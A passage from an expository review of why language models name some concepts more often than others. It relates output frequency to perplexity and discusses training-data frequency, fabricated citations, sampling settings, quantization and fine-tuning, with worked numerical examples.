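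A few names could also be responsible. If the four most common names in Mistral-Nemo's sample had failed, its correlation would have dropped from 0.20 to about −0.04. One of the four, "contractformation", is missing its space and passed only because the search found that string somewhere. If a model often puts numbers or symbols in front of its items, several of its common names could easily fail for that reason. Smaug's high failure rate may well reflect a real problem, but a list of its most common unverified names is needed to tell whether the model was inventing concepts or formatting them badly.

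### Does repetition separate real references from invented ones?

References to academic papers are a stricter test than legal terms, because a title has to match one particular work and is unlikely to pass just because it is an ordinary word. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercially available models for references in four fields, giving each model each request three times, and used software to look for the references in three scholarly databases. Of the references that a model gave in only one of the three runs, 28.6 per cent matched a real work, compared with 88.9 per cent of those it gave in two or more runs.

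This is output frequency on a very small scale, and the gap is far wider than in the legal lists. One likely reason is that a model can invent countless titles and so seldom repeats one, whereas a real title it has learned stays the same. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a similar difference using a score that is 0 when a model never repeats a title and approaches 1 when it keeps giving the same ones. Valid references scored up to 0.58 on average and invented ones up to 0.23. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), models that made up a reference generally produced a new one and rarely reused parts of fabrications already in the literature.

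Legal terms are short and built from common words, so a model that combines such words at random will often produce a phrase that some court has used. This makes how often the model names a term less useful for distinguishing real terms from invented ones.

Wording again explains part of Naser's gap. Of the references that did not match, 58.3 per cent fell just short of the threshold and were probably real works with faulty details. If a model garbles a real paper's title differently each time, it will produce several unmatched references that each appear only once. Repetition is therefore partly a sign that the work is real and partly a sign that the model reproduces its title accurately. Even so, about one in nine repeated references had no match.

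Agreement between different models was a stronger sign that a title was real. Titles given by only one model matched a real work 16.5 per cent of the time, those given by two models 87.4 per cent, and those given by three or more 95.6 per cent.

### A real name with a wrong explanation

A case citation, like a paper's title, has to identify a single work, in this case a court decision. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes a test in which models produced over 8,000 citations in response to about 100 legal drafting prompts. A check against CourtListener and the commercial database Westlaw found that 6.57 per cent of GPT-5.1's citations were invented. The centre adds that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less familiar ones, which take longer to check.

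A lawyer who finds that a cited case exists still has to read it to know whether it supports the argument. Similarly, the doctrine of last clear chance appears in the case law whether a model's explanation of it is correct or backwards. Hong and You's check would verify the name either way, because it doesn't test explanations.

Nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter found combine parts of a real work with false details. One cites Self-Refine, a real paper on having models revise their own answers, with the correct identifier but an invented author list and extra words in the title. Looking up the identifier leads to the real paper and so appears to confirm the reference. An automatic comparison of author names found only two of the nine, and someone had to read the entries to find the rest.

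## How could training-data frequency produce the relation?

Legal writing mentions *res judicata* far more often than last clear chance. If the same is true of a model's training text, this difference could make the model list *res judicata* more often and explain it in more predictable words. Output frequency and perplexity would then be correlated because training frequency affects both, even though neither affects the other.

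The account has three steps:

1. Training makes a name more probable in a list if it often appears in similar places in the training text.
2. Each passage about a doctrine also raises the probability of the facts and phrases in that passage. Many passages in varied wording make this effect larger and more lasting.
3. When a user asks about a well-covered doctrine, the model therefore has few likely continuations at most steps, which means low perplexity.

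Hong and You did not measure training frequency, so their results cannot test this account. They could not have measured it directly because Meta has not published Llama-3.1's training text. Evidence for the separate steps comes from other experiments, mostly on models with public or artificial training data. These experiments test facts and comparisons rather than open lists, so the step from training text to lists has the least support.

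### From the training text to a list

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the average negative log probability of the next token, known as the loss. Suppose the training text has 1,000 places where a list of legal concepts continues, and 20 of them continue with *res judicata*. If the model gives the name a probability of 0.02 in such places, its average loss on the choice between *res judicata* and everything else is

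$$-0.02\ln 0.02 - 0.98\ln 0.98 = 0.098$$

With a probability of 0.05 the loss would be 0.110, and with 0.005 it would be 0.111. The loss is lowest when the probability matches the share in the training text. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) uses a special case of this result, in which an ideal model trained on $N$ equally common names generates each with probability $1/N$.

In 8,192 answers, a name with a 0.02 probability of being listed first would open about 164 of them, and one with a 0.001 probability would open about 8. So differences in training frequency could easily produce differences in output frequency as large as those in Hong and You's samples.

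This argument depends on how often a name appears in text resembling the request, which can be very different from how often it appears overall. In the sample that Hong and You printed for Gemma-2-9B, "negligence per se" came up 369 times and "negligence" 198 times. Every mention of "negligence per se" contains the word "negligence", so the shorter name must be at least as common in the training text. "Jury" and "mortgage" each came up once, while "res ipsa loquitur" came up 179 times, probably because "res ipsa loquitur" has its own heading in any bar exam outline, whereas such outlines seldom list the everyday word "jury" as a concept.

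Words like "jury" would weaken the correlation between output frequency and perplexity. Gemma was presumably trained on a lot of text about juries and may well explain them in very predictable words, yet "jury" has the lowest possible output count.

Training frequency also cannot explain differences between the compressed versions of one model, because they all come from the same training text and were compressed after training. From the same number of answers, the AWQ-4bit version of Llama listed 6,878 legal concepts and the BNB-4bit version listed 4,029.

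*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models pick up the relative frequency of names, and that they do so early. Researchers trained the small model OLMo-2 1B from scratch and tested it every 200 steps on comparisons such as which of two countries has the larger area. Through step 1,000, or about 3 billion tokens, a frequency heuristic dominated its answers on subjects including country areas, people's birth years and university endowments. A model can evidently learn which names are common before it learns much about the things they refer to. This makes the first step more plausible, though choosing between two given names is easier than producing names unprompted.

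### Documents and correct answers

The best-known evidence that models learn facts better by seeing them more often in training comes from models that are now several years old. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that could have supplied the answers.

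They used entity linking, in which software matches names in text to entries in a database, so "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25 per cent on questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55 per cent on those with about 10,000. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this gap, because human annotators who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models given a paragraph containing the answer.

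To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages. They then chose 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, and barely changed on the others, where it was already poor.

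The deletions removed about 30 per cent of C4, so the second model also had about 30 per cent less training. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would do worse on those too. A third model, trained after deleting an equal amount of unrelated text, would have shown how much of the drop came from the missing facts. Still, less training probably doesn't explain most of a large drop on exactly the questions whose documents were deleted.

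### What each exposure adds

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how models learn facts one training step at a time. They wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, so that the facts could not have been in the earlier training data. They then resumed training partly trained OLMo models and inserted these passages into the normal training text. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and some ten times in different wording, with 100 steps between appearances. After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the key phrase in each of 1,800 test sentences.

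The log probability jumped each time the passage appeared, then slipped back as training continued on other text. With repeated appearances, the gains accumulated faster than they faded. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for statements that combined several of its facts.

Forgetting slowed over time. Chang and colleagues call the pattern a power law, but they fitted a logarithmic formula, in which the model loses the same share of the original gain each time the number of steps since the last appearance doubles. The gain would therefore eventually reach zero. From this they proposed a "learnability threshold": if mentions of a fact are so far apart that the gain from one disappears before the next, the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts.

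Suppose a gain takes 50,000 training steps to disappear. A fact that comes up every 1,000 steps would keep building on earlier gains, while one that comes up every 100,000 steps would start from nothing each time. This would explain why models do badly on rare facts, but it is a hypothesis. The researchers estimated the point of complete forgetting by extending fitted lines, and they note that the real threshold probably varies with the kind of fact and the amount of related material in the training text.

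Allen-Zhu and Li asked how many exposures a model needs to store facts efficiently. They trained small models on artificial biographies with randomly chosen details, such as birth date, employer and university. Because they had generated the facts, they could calculate how many bits of information each biography contained (47.6, excluding the person's name) and how many a model had stored.

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the details of nearly 4 million people after 1,000 exposures each, but about half as many after 100.

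The result implies that exposure has diminishing returns. Tenfold more exposure only doubled what a model could store, and Allen-Zhu and Li expected little further gain from longer training. This limit may affect bar exam concepts. Even last clear chance appears in many court decisions and torts textbooks, so Llama may have had enough text to learn the basic rule. Extra mentions of *res judicata* would then do little to make Llama's explanation of it more predictable, and the correlation would be weak even if the common-cause account were right.

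### Traces of frequency inside the model

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of training-data frequency in the numbers a model computes internally. They studied 24 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays.

For each kind of fact, the researchers tried to approximate how the model gets from a subject to an answer with a single linear formula, which multiplies the model's internal numbers for a subject such as "Miles Davis" by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. They then used the formula to edit the internal numbers and checked how often the edit changed the model's answer as intended, for instance from "trumpet" to "guitar". A high success rate means that the model handles that kind of fact in a simple, consistent way.

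The researchers also counted how often subjects and answers appeared together in the roughly 2 trillion tokens used to train OLMo. Across kinds of fact, the average count correlated at 0.82 with how often the edits worked. Counts of the subjects alone correlated at 0.66 and counts of the answers alone at 0.59. Edits worked almost every time once subject and answer had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (an older open model) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. This held regardless of when in training the count reached that level.

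One exception was stars and their constellations. Their names appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time when given five examples. Guessing is easier here because some star names indicate the constellation (Alpha Centauri is in Centaurus) and there are fewer than a hundred constellations. Still, the result suggests that a low count of paired names doesn't prove that a model lacks a fact.

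Merullo and colleagues then tried to predict training frequency from a model's behaviour. This matters for the common-cause account, because if frequent facts reliably received higher probabilities, it should be possible to estimate their frequencies from those probabilities. Predictions based on the model's accuracy and the log probability of the correct answer were scarcely better than guessing the average count when the predictor had not seen that kind of fact before. For how often an answer such as "the Beatles" occurs, they were typically off by a factor of about 67. Adding the measurements of the linear formula reduced the error to a factor of about 8.

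Individual predictions could still be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, but for GPT-J, a version of the predictor fitted on OLMo estimated 5,826 occurrences from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother.

The weak result for probabilities is evidence against a strong link between training frequency and confidence, at least across different kinds of fact. Questions about birthplaces and currencies differ in how many plausible answers they have, which affects the answers' probabilities regardless of training frequency. Legal doctrines are more similar to one another, so the link between frequency and confidence could be stronger for them.

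### From stored facts to lower perplexity

All these experiments measure the correct answer or facts the researchers already have, whereas self-scored perplexity covers everything the model writes, including the many words that state no particular fact.

Suppose an explanation of last clear chance gives the year of *Davies v. Mann*. A model that has stored the year may assign almost all its probability to 1842, while one that hasn't may divide its probability evenly among 20 years, so that whichever year it writes has a probability of only 0.05.

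Hong and You's correlation for uncompressed Llama predicts a difference in perplexity between two legal concepts whose counts are one standard deviation apart. One guess at a missing detail, like one unusual surname, can raise the perplexity of a 100-token explanation by about that much. For radiology, the predicted difference is about as large as the effect of two such guesses. Missing details could therefore account for the whole relation, but an effect this small could have many other sources.

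The artificial biographies give a rough upper limit on how much missing facts could raise perplexity. On a 70-token biography, a model that knew none of the details and spread its probability evenly over the possibilities would have a perplexity about 1.6 times that of a model that knew them all ($2^{47.6/70}$). Few explanations contain as many arbitrary facts as these biographies, in which every sentence supplies one. For this reason, Allen-Zhu and Li consider the average loss over all words a poor measure of stored knowledge and add up the loss on only the fact-bearing tokens. Doing the same for Llama's explanations would show whether rare doctrines have higher perplexity because of names, dates and rules, or because of ordinary wording.

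A model can also be confident without having learned a fact, because it may leave out the year or give a stock answer. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that training rewards a common, generic continuation when the true one is rare, such as describing someone born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant. The generic text would have low perplexity, which weakens the link between training frequency and perplexity.

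Phrases that appear often in the training data could also have lower perplexity. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* gives some evidence of this in Pythia, an open model trained on the Pile. The researchers collected 4,701 six-token stretches of its output in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. In text about drugs, 67 per cent of the stretches had an exact match in the Pile, compared with 25 per cent in text about nuclear physics. The text about drugs also had more long predictable passages. The researchers think this is because the Pile includes a lot of biomedical literature.

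Overall, though, only 41 per cent of the stretches had a match, and about a fifth of all stretches repeated part of the prompt. The search may have missed some matches because it divided text into tokens differently from Pythia. So copying phrases from the training text is one source of low perplexity, but probably not the main one.

### What a raw count of mentions misses

A model can know much more about one doctrine than about another with the same number of mentions, partly because many mentions, such as those in lists of exam topics, give only the name. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy across all questions correlated with the number of documents naming the subject and with the number naming the answer. But neither count correlated with accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

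Counting two names together is better but still inexact. Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent had some relevant information. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact only when both names occur in the same sentence, such as "Boeing 747" and "Boeing Commercial Airplanes". This stricter rule excludes many irrelevant documents, but it would miss a textbook that names a doctrine in one sentence and states the rule in the next.

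**Duplicates and paraphrases.** A thousand copies of one web page count as a thousand mentions. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, ten identical passages produced a larger immediate gain than ten paraphrases, but the gain faded faster, and the two were about level by the end of the test. The paraphrases' advantage in slowing forgetting was less consistent in the most fully trained model. Allen-Zhu and Li found a larger difference in whether models could use the facts. Models trained on artificial biographies with one fixed wording each could complete the original sentences, but after further training on questions about some of the people, they could answer almost no questions about the others. Models trained on varied wordings could answer most of those questions. Identical copies might therefore lower the perplexity of an explanation worded like the copied text without giving the model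 a fact it can use elsewhere.

How well a model stores a fact also depends on the rest of its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about a huge number of other invented people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored about 20 times less useful information than they had without the extra text. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored about 1.3 times less than models given 100 exposures without the extra text. But when the extra text repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did no harm. Putting a special marker before each useful biography reduced the twentyfold loss to a factor of 2. A model may thus learn a fact better from a hundred mentions in a collection of law reports than from a hundred scattered across low-quality web pages, especially if something marks the law reports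 as a distinct source.

**Synthetic text.** Developers can also increase the number of mentions by having a model rewrite documents. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, Llama 2 rewrote each biography 40 times, sometimes adding invented details, and the models trained on the results stored only slightly less knowledge per parameter. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), researchers trained OLMo-2 7B further on blog posts, forum answers and textbooks written by other models. OLMo's later accuracy on factual questions correlated at 0.68 with how many words those models had produced, but did not depend on how large they were or how well they knew the subject.

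All the training runs had the same token budget, so a generator that wrote more words probably gave OLMo more varied text rather than more text. With only 11 cases, however, the 95 per cent interval for that correlation runs from about 0.13 to 0.91. Synthetic passages also make training mentions harder to count, because they look like independent sources but may all derive from one document and repeat its errors.

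### A toy model of the common cause

Let $T$ be a concept's training frequency, $F$ its output frequency and $P$ the perplexity of its explanation. Rescale all three to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that

$$F = aT + e_F, \qquad P = bT + e_P$$

Here $a$ is the correlation between training frequency and output frequency, and $b$ is the correlation between training frequency and perplexity. The terms $e_F$ and $e_P$ stand for everything else that affects each quantity. If training frequency is the only common cause, these terms are unrelated to $T$ and to each other. Multiplying the two equations and averaging over concepts then leaves only one term:

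$$r_{FP} = ab$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $b = -0.5$, the correlation between output frequency and perplexity is −0.30. This is weaker than either link because other factors also affect output frequency and perplexity. Squaring −0.30 gives the share of the variation in perplexity that output frequency accounts for, 9 per cent. This understates the role of training frequency, which would account for 25 per cent.

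An observed correlation of −0.30 does not reveal $a$ or $b$, because many pairs of values have that product:

| Training and output frequency ($a$) | Training frequency and perplexity ($b$) | Product | Variation in perplexity due to training frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.33 | −0.30 | 11% |
| 0.60 | −0.50 | −0.30 | 25% |
| 0.35 | −0.86 | −0.30 | 74% |

If the values in the top row were correct, lists would be an excellent guide to what is common in the training text, but the training text would have little effect on confidence. If those in the bottom row were correct, lists would be a poor guide, but the training text would strongly affect confidence. The correlation implies only that neither link can be weaker than 0.30, since the other cannot exceed 1.

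Even this holds only if output frequency and perplexity have no other common cause. Debris in the lists or the predictability of a name could also affect both. If these added $c$ to the correlation, it would be $ab + c$. With $a = 0.2$, $b = -0.2$ and $c = -0.26$, the correlation would be −0.30, but training frequency would account for only −0.04 of it.

Measuring $T$ would help to separate these cases. Researchers could run Hong and You's steps on an OLMo model and count how often each concept appears in its public training text. If that count correlated at 0.6 with output frequency and at −0.5 with perplexity, it would account for the whole −0.30 correlation between the two, since 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.30. If the correlations were 0.4 and −0.4, it would account for −0.16 and leave −0.14 unexplained.

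The count would have to be accurate, though. Suppose the common-cause account is entirely right, but the count correlates at only 0.8 with the exposure that matters because it includes duplicates and bare mentions. The two measured correlations would shrink to 0.48 and −0.40, with a product of −0.19. The remaining −0.11 of the relation would look like evidence of another cause.

Such counts are feasible. *LUMOS* (2026) searched OLMo 2's entire training text for exact names and compared very frequent entities with entities that appear exactly once. A public collection might also serve as a rough substitute for Llama's private one. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. But those questions ranged from very common to very rare subjects, and the agreement could be much lower among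 obscure legal doctrines.

An experiment that sets training frequency directly would avoid both the counting problem and the other common causes. Researchers could invent several hundred legal doctrines, randomly assign each one 10, 100 or 1,000 mentions in varied wording, and add these mentions to the training text, much as Chang and colleagues did with their invented facts. They could then ask the trained model for lists and explanations. Because the assignment would be random, any consistent difference between the groups in output frequency or perplexity would be an effect of training frequency.

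## How do sampling and fine-tuning change which concepts a model names?

How often a model names a concept changes with the sampling settings, the wording of the request, compression and fine-tuning, even though the training text is fixed once training ends. Counts from a set of lists therefore can't substitute for counts from the training text.

### Temperature and top-p

Temperature, written $T$, controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

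$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a list can continue with either of two tokens, which have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the software squares the probabilities to get 0.64 and 0.04. It then divides each by their sum, 0.68, to get about 0.94 and 0.06. A temperature of 1 leaves the original probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 2 gives about 0.67 and 0.33.

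Temperature affects rare concepts much more. Gemma listed *res judicata* about 90 times as often as last clear chance (361 times versus 4). If a single token choice produced that ratio, a temperature of 0.5 would raise it to about 8,100 and a temperature of 2 would lower it to about 9.5. For every 361 mentions of *res judicata*, last clear chance would then appear on average 0.04 times at the lower temperature and 38 times at the higher one.

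Top-p removes improbable tokens altogether. The software ranks the tokens, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to at least $p$, and drops the rest. If a list can start with "negligence" (0.50), "hearsay" (0.30), "res" (0.12), "laches" (0.05) or "last" (0.03), a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the first three, which add up to 0.92. Dividing by 0.92 raises their probabilities to 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. No list can now start with "laches" or "last", however many the software draws.

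Hong and You measured the effect of top-p sampling on the uncompressed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight runs of 2,048 lists for each setting and the usual limit of 16 tokens. Plain sampling produced about 155 legal concepts per run, a top-p of 0.95 about 98, and a top-p of 0.90 about 66. The overlap between runs, which is the number of concepts two runs share divided by the number that appear in either, rose from 0.27 to 0.39 and then 0.45. Top-p thus makes a survey of concepts look more reliable, largely because it removes the rare ones that differ from run to run.

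A higher temperature makes rare concepts more likely to appear, but also invalid ones. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the ranked tokens at single steps of generation and found valid and invalid ones mixed together far down the ranking. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, which moves probability to both. This fits the rare names in Hong and You's samples, where "learned hand rule", a real test for negligence, appears as often as "yoksa", Turkish for "or else".

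Banayeeanzade and colleagues also proved that the loss of variety builds up over a sequence of choices. They assumed that every valid token ranks above every invalid one and that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. Under these assumptions, if nearly every answer must be valid, the effective share of valid answers that the model produces is at most about $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of steps with more than one valid token. With three such steps, the limit is about one-eighth.

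Their test with US states shows that this has little to do with ignorance. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Hong and You's perplexity experiment, to name a random state. When they gave the software the number of valid tokens at each step and it kept exactly that many from the top of the ranking, Llama produced all the states evenly and without errors at a suitable temperature. Llama had therefore ranked every valid token above every invalid one. Top-p and similar rules did worse because they could not determine where the valid tokens ended.

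### Wording of the request

Hong and You also tried five wordings of their legal request on Qwen. One asked for concepts "commonly appearing in United States bar exam materials", and another for concepts "studied for" the exam. The average overlap between the concepts from two wordings was 0.22.

Even repeated runs of a single wording overlapped by only 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.22 for different wordings. If the lists were of equal size, repeated runs would share about 42 to 49 per cent of their concepts, and different wordings about 36 per cent. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from the random draw of rare concepts. Some of the rest comes from the number of concepts, since the wording about exam materials produced about 102 per run and the original about 164. Lists of those sizes could not overlap by more than 0.62 even if the larger contained all of the smaller.

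### Compression

Compression changes the number of concepts far more than wording does. Hong and You report the following counts for Qwen in law, from 8,192 lists. The average lengths come from dividing each count by the published number of concepts per 10,000 tokens.

| Version of Qwen | Distinct concepts | Tokens per list | Concepts shared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (uncompressed) | 384 | 6.4 | – |
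| GPTQ-Int8 | 371 | 6.0 | 168 |
| BNB-4bit | 335 | 5.1 | 148 |
| AWQ-4bit | 1,052 | 15.9 | 215 |
| GPTQ-Int4 | 55 | 2.3 | 25 |

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) compresses a model while protecting the roughly 1 per cent of weights that matter most for its internal signals. Surprisingly, the compressed Qwen listed 2.7 times as many concepts as the original. Much of the explanation is that the AWQ version nearly always continued to the 16-token limit, while the uncompressed version usually ended its list after about two concepts (third column).

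Hong and You also report counts for smaller numbers of lists, which makes it possible to compare versions at equal length. By interpolation, the AWQ version would have produced about 580 concepts from as many tokens as the uncompressed model wrote, or 1.5 times the uncompressed model's total rather than 2.7 times. Length explains only part of GPTQ-Int4's collapse, because the uncompressed model would have produced about 190 concepts from the same number of tokens. The comparison is simpler for Llama because its uncompressed and AWQ versions both filled almost all the space available. The AWQ version still listed 31 per cent more concepts.

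Hong and You suggest that AWQ may preserve access to rare knowledge, but concede that it may only flatten the output distribution, much as a higher temperature would. Compression is very unlikely to have added new doctrines to the model, so the extra names may be real concepts that the original model encoded but seldom listed, or they may be noise.

There are some signs that AWQ flattens the distribution of names. Repeated runs of the AWQ version overlap less than those of the original for both Qwen and Llama, as one would expect if more rare names had a chance of appearing. Llama's explanations also had a slightly higher mean perplexity under AWQ, at 2.67 against 2.51 in law and 2.46 against 2.36 in radiology. The extra concepts could still be real, since a flatter distribution would bring out real rare concepts as well as spurious ones.

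Hong and You propose matching the versions' temperatures but have not yet done so. If the uncompressed model listed as many concepts as AWQ when its temperature was raised to match AWQ's entropy, flattening would be enough to explain the extra names. Checking those names against court records would also help, because the published check covers only uncompressed models.

### Topics that models choose without a request

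Models also vary in how readily they bring up law unprompted, which a request for legal concepts hides. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." They left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, because with it the models tended to ask what the user wanted. They collected 256,000 texts and used a language model to label the subjects.

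The four model families differed clearly in what they wrote. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote about programming in 27.1 per cent of its texts and mathematics in 24.6 per cent. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1 per cent. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6 per cent of its texts, and GPT-OSS in less than 0.05 per cent. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou think this is because its training used many of them.

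Less than 0.2 per cent of GPT-OSS's texts were about law, the lowest share of any family, but Kwon and Zou write that it is not necessarily worse on legal benchmarks. They give no scores for this claim, and the benchmark paper they cite is from 2023, before GPT-OSS existed. The claim is plausible because a legal question supplies a topic that the model rarely produces unprompted, but testing it requires directly comparing legal accuracy across the four families.

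### How fine-tuning narrows the output

Developers usually fine-tune a base model in two stages before releasing it as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example answers, and in preference tuning it learns to produce the kinds of answers raters prefer. Researchers often call the whole process alignment tuning.

A small number of examples can noticeably change what a model writes about. Some models write remarkably often about a character named Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in the data used after its main training. That is very little text compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern training corpus, so overall training frequency would have poorly predicted how often the model wrote about Elias.

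Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing at the level of tokens. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token. Like perplexity, it can be read as a number of equally likely choices. They drew 50 outputs per prompt from base and fine-tuned versions of Llama, on tasks that included news, stories and exam questions. Fine-tuning typically made the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller. The drop could be much larger at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2.

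The training stage that reduced variety most differed between models. In OLMo-2 7B, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor on a story-writing task by 42.3 per cent and preference tuning lowered it by 20.5 per cent. In the 13B version, preference tuning had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) likewise found that two models with the same three training stages lost variety at different stages. When a model's answers were still varied after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning sharply reduced the probability of the rare ones.

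Raters' tastes may be one cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar-sounding text, which they call typicality bias, and that preference tuning passes this bias on to the model. In the standard mathematical form of preference tuning, the ideal result multiplies each answer's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to its earlier version. If raters give a bonus of $\alpha \ln p_{\text{old}}$ for familiarity, then among equally good answers

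$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{\alpha \ln p_{\text{old}}}{\beta}\right) = p_{\text{old}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the temperature formula. With $\alpha = \beta$ the power is 2, so two equally good answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 end up at 0.94 and 0.06, as they would at a temperature of 0.5. Here the change is in the model's weights, so even a user who samples at a temperature of 1 gets the narrowed distribution.

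Narrowing is common but not inevitable. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuned models wrote much less varied stories than their base versions, and that larger fine-tuned models mostly wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's output can also be more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

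### Do different models give the same answers?

If fine-tuning pushed all models towards the same familiar answers, many models might list a concept often because of this shared tendency. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made a strong case that models give similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper described the results as two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

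Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, which repeats the test with 15 newer models. Of the models' 750 answers, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river and 13.6 per cent to a weaver, and some made several comparisons. Another 23 comparisons each appeared in fewer than seven answers. The paper also questions the original study's measure of similarity. That study used a score of 0.8 as the threshold for calling two answers alike, but 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt exceeded it.

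They don't dispute that one answer dominates, which is a good example of output frequency differing from training frequency. "Time is money" must be among the most common comparisons in English, yet only 4.1 per cent of the answers compared time to currency. A request for a metaphor probably leads the model to draw on poetic text, and fine-tuning may then have made the river comparison even more likely. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell how much of the concentration is peculiar to models.

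### Lower perplexity without more knowledge

Narrowing a model's output distribution lowers the perplexity it assigns to its own text almost by definition, because the perplexity of a long sampled text tracks the average entropy of its tokens. Yang and colleagues confirmed this link on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that it became closer as the answers got longer.

Suppose a base model writes a 100-token explanation of last clear chance. Forty tokens involve a choice of wording and have a probability of 0.2 each, five state facts that the model is uncertain about and have a probability of 0.25 each, and the other 55 have a probability of 0.9 each. The perplexity is 2.16. Fine-tuning then teaches the model a standard format, which raises the probability of each wording token to 0.6 and does not change the others. The perplexity falls to 1.39, although the model's uncertainty about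 the facts is the same.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that real models behave similarly. They let the base model Llama-3-70B write answers, but whenever its most probable token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor dropped quickly. A few words in an assistant's style can hardly have given the larger model any new facts, so they seem to have steered it towards predictable kinds of text that it could already write.

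Perplexity also depends on how the software calculates probabilities. Yang and colleagues score tokens after top-p has removed the improbable ones and rescaled the probabilities of the rest. With a top-p of 0.9, rescaling can lower the perplexity of a given text by up to 10 per cent, or up to 0.25 for an explanation with a perplexity of 2.51. Hong and You's correlations for the uncompressed Llama predict a smaller difference in perplexity between concepts whose counts are one standard deviation apart, about 0.07 in law and 0.14 in radiology. Perplexities from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies calculated probabilities the same way.

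These effects would produce a correlation between output frequency and perplexity only if fine-tuning narrowed some explanations more than others, which it may do. If the example answers used to tune Llama included many about *res judicata* and none about last clear chance, tuning could make the model list *res judicata* more often and explain it more formulaically. Fine-tuning would then be a common cause of both measurements, separate from the main training text. Repeating Hong and You's method on the public versions of OLMo-2 from before and after each tuning stage would show whether the correlation grows.

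### When a model never names a concept

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a certain doctrine in each list. Under ordinary sampling, the chance that it never appears in 8,192 lists is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{8{,}192} \approx 0.44$$

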